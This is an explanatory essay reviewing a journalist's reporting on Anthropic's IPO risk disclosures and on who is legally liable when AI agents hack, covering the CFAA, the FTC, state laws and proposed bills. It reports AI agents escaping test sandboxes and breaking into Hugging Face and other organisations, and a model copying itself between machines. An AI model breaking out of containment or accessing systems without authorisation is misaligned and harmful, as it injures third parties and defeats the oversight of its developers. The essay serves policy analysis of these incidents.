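In October, Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, because it was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Johnson (2026) went through the parts on security and regulation in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*. The "all" in the headline overstates his coverage, since 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

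Anthropic wrote that it expected foreign governments and criminals to try harder to get its latest models as the models became better at hacking. An attack using Claude could lead to lawsuits and damage the company's reputation, and the company might struggle to buy insurance for some incidents. AI agents add another risk, because every outside tool or database they use is a possible route for prompt injection, an attack that was also a problem for OpenAI's Atlas browser. Anthropic also warned about governments. The Commerce Department had placed export controls on two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in October the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information about the safety and security of its products.

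Companies planning to sell shares normally list every risk they can think of, partly so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding one. A statement that something "could" happen is therefore weak evidence that the company expects it. Anthropic's statements about things that have already happened deserve more weight. Johnson reported that the company acknowledged it had gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and might do so again. That is a striking admission from a company known for caution, although the phrase doesn't indicate how serious the gaps were. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) also describes actual misuse, in cases where attackers used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026.

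Johnson asked Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, about the filing. Yoon said that Anthropic had consistently put profit ahead of safer AI. Yoon said the company was moving "pretty much as fast as humanly possible" despite the risks it listed, arguing that it could not make AI safe from second place. Yoon also blamed Anthropic for speeding up everyone else, saying the release of the Mythos and Fable models had pushed OpenAI to change "its entire corporate strategy" to catch up.

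Anthropic has partly conceded the point in its documents. It told investors that it must "balance safety considerations against commercial objectives", among other pressures, whereas Amodei had written a month earlier that the company tried to put "prudence over profit". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, also admitted that being ahead "accelerates the field". He argues that a leading company can move its rivals towards better safety practices, for example by attracting recruits who care about them. He wrote that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that stopping development would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In the filing, the company presented the share offering as a way to reduce the risks of AI, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include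 Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

This argument is hard to settle because nobody knows what the industry would look like without Anthropic. Yoon's claim about speed is easier to test, and it is somewhat exaggerated. By early December Johnson was covering Anthropic's six-week delay over the security of its latest model, which a company going as fast as humanly possible would not accept. Yoon's claim about OpenAI is harder to check. OpenAI's strategy may well have changed after the Mythos release, but it and Anthropic had been competing for years.

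Yoon also argued that AI companies may not need models capable of dangerous hacking in order to compete. He cited Chinese open-weight models, which people use worldwide even though, he said, they can't chain together complex attacks. Zhou and Freeman's tests cast some doubt on that last claim, since the Chinese model GLM-5.2 copied itself from machine to machine, though only in a simplified setting. It may also be difficult to leave out hacking ability, because a model that is good at finding flaws in code for programmers to fix will be good at finding flaws to exploit.

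Yoon and Martin both think Anthropic's words and actions don't fit together. Martin thinks the company exaggerates the danger, while Yoon takes the danger seriously and asks why Anthropic keeps adding to it. A reader of Johnson's September article could conclude that ordinary security work will mostly be enough, but Yoon's October criticism suggests that companies will not do enough of it while they are racing.

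The two articles come closest to agreeing on the need for outside oversight. Summarising his conversations with experts, Johnson wrote in September of a "glaring absence" of oversight by federal regulators or "truly independent third-party review". Yoon's criticism also supports outside oversight, because if commercial pressure affects a company's decisions about safety, someone outside the company has to check them. Amodei agrees at least in part. He has proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with some. But Anthropic did so voluntarily, and without a law requiring it, the company could end the arrangement.

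## Who answers for a hack by an AI agent? His reporting on law and Congress

In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, published on 2 October 2026, Johnson (2026) reported that policymakers, regulators and lawyers largely agreed that AI companies should answer for break-ins by their agents, but not on which law could make them do so. He interviewed members of Congress, former law enforcement officials and cybersecurity lawyers, and found that nearly every legal option had serious problems.

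### Intent under the hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, is the obvious law to apply to a hack by an AI agent. Security researchers have long complained that it is too broad, but Johnson reported that it may be too narrow for agentic hacks because prosecutors have to prove intent. He cited Justice Department guidance that they must show the accused knew, at the time of access, why it was unauthorised.

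Suppose a man tells an AI agent to get into a company's network and copy its customer list, knowing he doesn't have permission. The agent may choose its own method, but the man intended the access, and prosecutors can treat the agent as his tool, much like a malicious program. Now suppose a developer gives its agent a hacking exercise inside a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off. The agent gets out and breaks into another company to find the answers. The developer intended to run a test, nobody there chose the target, and they learned of the break-in only later. On Johnson's reading of the law, this developer has a strong defence.

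Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge for such hacks under current law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, seemed to suggest the opposite at a Senate hearing on 30 September, when he said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports on the Hugging Face hack would make them read like an indictment containing a confession. But that replacement changes the legal position, because a company can be guilty of a crime an employee commits at work on the basis of the employee's intent, and software has no intent that a court would recognise. Ohm accepted at the same hearing that the need to prove intent could limit criminal cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

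Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, was more willing to use the CFAA. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it hadn't known its models might do this. The dates weaken his argument, because OpenAI didn't disclose the Hugging Face hack until July. Anthropic's earliest known break-in was in April, and Google's was in May (Uren, 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*), so these cases don't show a company carrying on after a public warning.

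Kajunju's argument is stronger for hacks after July. Even then, knowing that an agent might hack someone is different from knowing that it is inside a particular company's network without permission. A developer that saw the break-in in its logs but let the test continue would be in a much worse position.

It is still an open question whether a company could be liable under the CFAA for what an autonomous agent does, as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) noted in August in *AI Gone Rogue*. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) recalls an older case, in which a court convicted Robert Morris under the act for a worm that in 1988 disabled parts of the early internet. He hadn't meant to cause the damage, but he had released a program designed to get into other people's computers. The case suggests that an AI developer couldn't defend itself just by saying it meant no harm, but could argue that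 it never meant its agent to enter the victim's computers.

An August 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals leaves this problem unresolved. The case concerned a Perplexity browser agent that shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, but Perplexity got around Amazon's blocking by leaving out the identifying user-agent text, which cloaked websites also check. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March, as Wu recounted in a commentary for a Harvard law journal's digest, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the order. Techdirt explains that, under the ruling, a person does the "accessing", not the agent, and that the hard part is deciding which person.

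Nobody told OpenAI's agents to go into Hugging Face's servers, whereas a shopper had told the agent in the Amazon case to go to Amazon. The ruling makes it harder to treat an agent as the hacker, but it doesn't establish which human, if any, should be treated as the hacker instead. It also came in a civil dispute over a preliminary order, so it is only indirect guidance for a prosecution. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, likewise argued that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. Johnson's account of the CFAA is therefore well supported.

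### The FTC, the states and civil lawsuits

Some of Johnson's sources preferred the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and generally doesn't have to prove intent. Johnson wrote that regulators such as the FTC could "investigate and fine" developers by defining unauthorised hacks as an unfair or deceptive practice. Fines are harder to get than this suggests, because the FTC can usually seek them only if a company breaks an existing order against it or a rule on the practice.

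Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has in the past taken a narrow view of the agency's powers. Zweifel-Keegan recalled in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson dissented two years ago when the agency acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson argued that the FTC must prove substantial injury that people couldn't avoid to find a practice unfair, and that it shouldn't punish a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. The second objection has little force against OpenAI, which was running the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face. The injury requirement could be harder to overcome. Techdirt also gave the lack of serious damage as a reason to doubt that prosecutors could make a criminal case.

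State laws written for AI would not cover most of these hacks. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized MIT Technology Review's reporting. To qualify, an incident must cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. Ordinary consumer protection laws may be more useful. Daniel Wilf-Townsend of Georgetown told MLex (2026) that they are "most flexible" when state attorneys general use them, because attorneys general don't have to tie a case to one consumer.

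The victim of a hack could also sue. The CFAA allows civil suits, but only over a violation of the act, so intent would be an issue again. A negligence claim avoids this issue but requires the victim to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that more frequent incidents could make such harm easier to foresee. Kajunju's argument about repeated hacks may therefore be more useful in a civil case than in a criminal one. So far, the best-known victim, Hugging Face, has chosen not to sue OpenAI, according to Newsroom America.

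Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a company in this position was a bit like a tiger's owner who hadn't locked the cage. Nelson's comparison is about carelessness, but under traditional law a tiger's owner may have to pay for injuries even if the cage was locked. Ohm asked Congress to apply this principle, called strict liability, to AI developers. Victims would no longer have to argue about which precautions were reasonable, but a company would owe them the same amount however careful it had been.

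### Hawley's bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to change the CFAA itself. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by 1 October. The bill would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking, and developers if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

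Developers of frontier models test whether their agents can hack, so they could hardly deny knowing about the ability. Most cases would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. Civil suits often address that question, but it is an uncomfortable basis for a prison sentence. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a guilty state of mind as what separates wrongful acts from innocent ones in most criminal cases, and "should have known" is a much lower standard. Bailey raised a different doubt, telling Johnson that it might not help for Congress to change the CFAA, because such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral".

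In December Johnson described Hawley's plan as a suggestion that lawmakers make AI developers criminally liable. By then the plan was a bill that also covered operators and civil liability. It had not become law, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. An earlier bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin would instead classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over harm the systems cause, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

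### The Trump administration's position

Another of Johnson's 2026 articles for CyberScoop, "Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?", has a photo caption saying that the administration "has been moving to regulate AI models for cybersecurity use". But in June, days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been much less keen on strict requirements for companies. At the end of September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House. Trump called them "morally binding", but a moral obligation alone is not enforceable in court.

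Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, took a tougher line. He told a House committee on 15 September that the best way to guarantee safety was for AI companies to be "liable for what they build and generate", Uren reported. Bessent objected to companies asking for legal protection instead. His view is compatible with the White House's dislike of strict rules, because a government can let companies choose their precautions and still make them pay when those precautions fail. But this approach requires a law that holds companies liable, and it is uncertain which law does so for agentic hacks.

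On 14 October, Johnson reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted the administration to go further and called for federal safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape their sandboxes. Two days later, in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), he covered new voluntary guidance from CISA, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department on making AI tests more secure.

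### The SAFE AI Act

A proposal in the House would replace some of this voluntary action with legal duties. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Companies that build frontier models would have to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. They would face civil penalties for violations, and the government would get emergency authority to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

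This differs from Hawley's approach, which mostly takes effect after an agent has hacked someone. A reporting duty could apply to a hack that did little damage, where nobody has much reason to sue. Its effect would depend on which incidents must be reported, since the state laws already require reports but set a very high threshold.

Johnson summarised the outline in December and added that companies would have to disclose their autonomous research and development practices. His summary leaves out the emergency power, probably the provision that companies would fear most, and the proposal's relationship with state law. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules. A draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June would instead override some state laws, Axios reported.

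The SAFE AI Act isn't yet a bill that Congress can vote on. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and working with the committees responsible. Narrower bills also have sponsors from both parties. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, one of its sponsors. Sabin (2026) reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that another bill, by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would create security standards for AI agents.

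### The December hearing

The House Oversight Committee discussed the hacks on 2 December, a month after midterm elections in which opposition to AI was prominent. The main dispute in Johnson's article, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026), is over whether Congress should impose new duties or press agencies to use the laws they have. Democrats promised investigations and new rules from January. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said that companies building models capable of such breaches must also secure the systems they run them on. He did not accept that a model could be "too strong or unpredictable to control" if the company had left gaps in its own defences.

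Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to require companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents, and give independent evaluators enough access to check their safeguards. He argued that the industry could not be left to regulate itself. His organisation had made the same case in September in a coalition letter that asked the Senate for binding government standards (ARI, 2026).

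A duty to test models before release would not have prevented the known break-ins, because they happened during tests. More testing could give agents more chances to escape if companies don't improve their sandboxes. Frost's demand deals with this problem more directly. Plummer's reporting duty would also have helped because, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI said nothing about some of the incidents in May until outside researchers found them.

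Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fell short before considering new ones. He mentioned the CFAA and laws against fraud and theft. He also worried that a regulation would take two or three years to develop, and that the technology would look "entirely different" by then. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules into law, but a weaker one against a duty to report break-ins, which would make sense even if the technology changed.

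After Burlison's comments, Johnson pointed out that the CFAA requires intent and that in many of the reported cases no human had asked for a hack. That is a fair reply for these incidents. But Johnson had just described Burlison as talking about "AI misuse", and the CFAA works well against a person who deliberately uses an agent to break in. The two cases need different answers, and Johnson doesn't separate them in the article.

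Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, gave a stronger argument for existing law. He said the hacks traced back to human decisions, because people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the tests. The law could require companies to take reasonable care in those decisions and hold them responsible when they didn't. Chilson also wanted the FTC to be more aggressive. His argument largely avoids the problem of intent, since a careless company can be liable for a break-in it never wanted. But it doesn't ensure that anyone finds out about the break-in, and a regulator can't investigate one that the company keeps secret.

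Johnson's December article attributes the Hugging Face hack to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which differs from other accounts. Tucker, reporting for the Associated Press, attributes it to OpenAI's system alone and says that Anthropic's models hacked three other organisations. The companies disclosed these as separate events, OpenAI on 21 July and Anthropic on 30 July, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which warned against conflating them because the circumstances and failures were different. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through an unknown flaw they had found. In some of Anthropic's tests, the model was told that everything around it was simulated, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet, as Techdirt explained. A court assessing negligence would have to judge those two mistakes separately.
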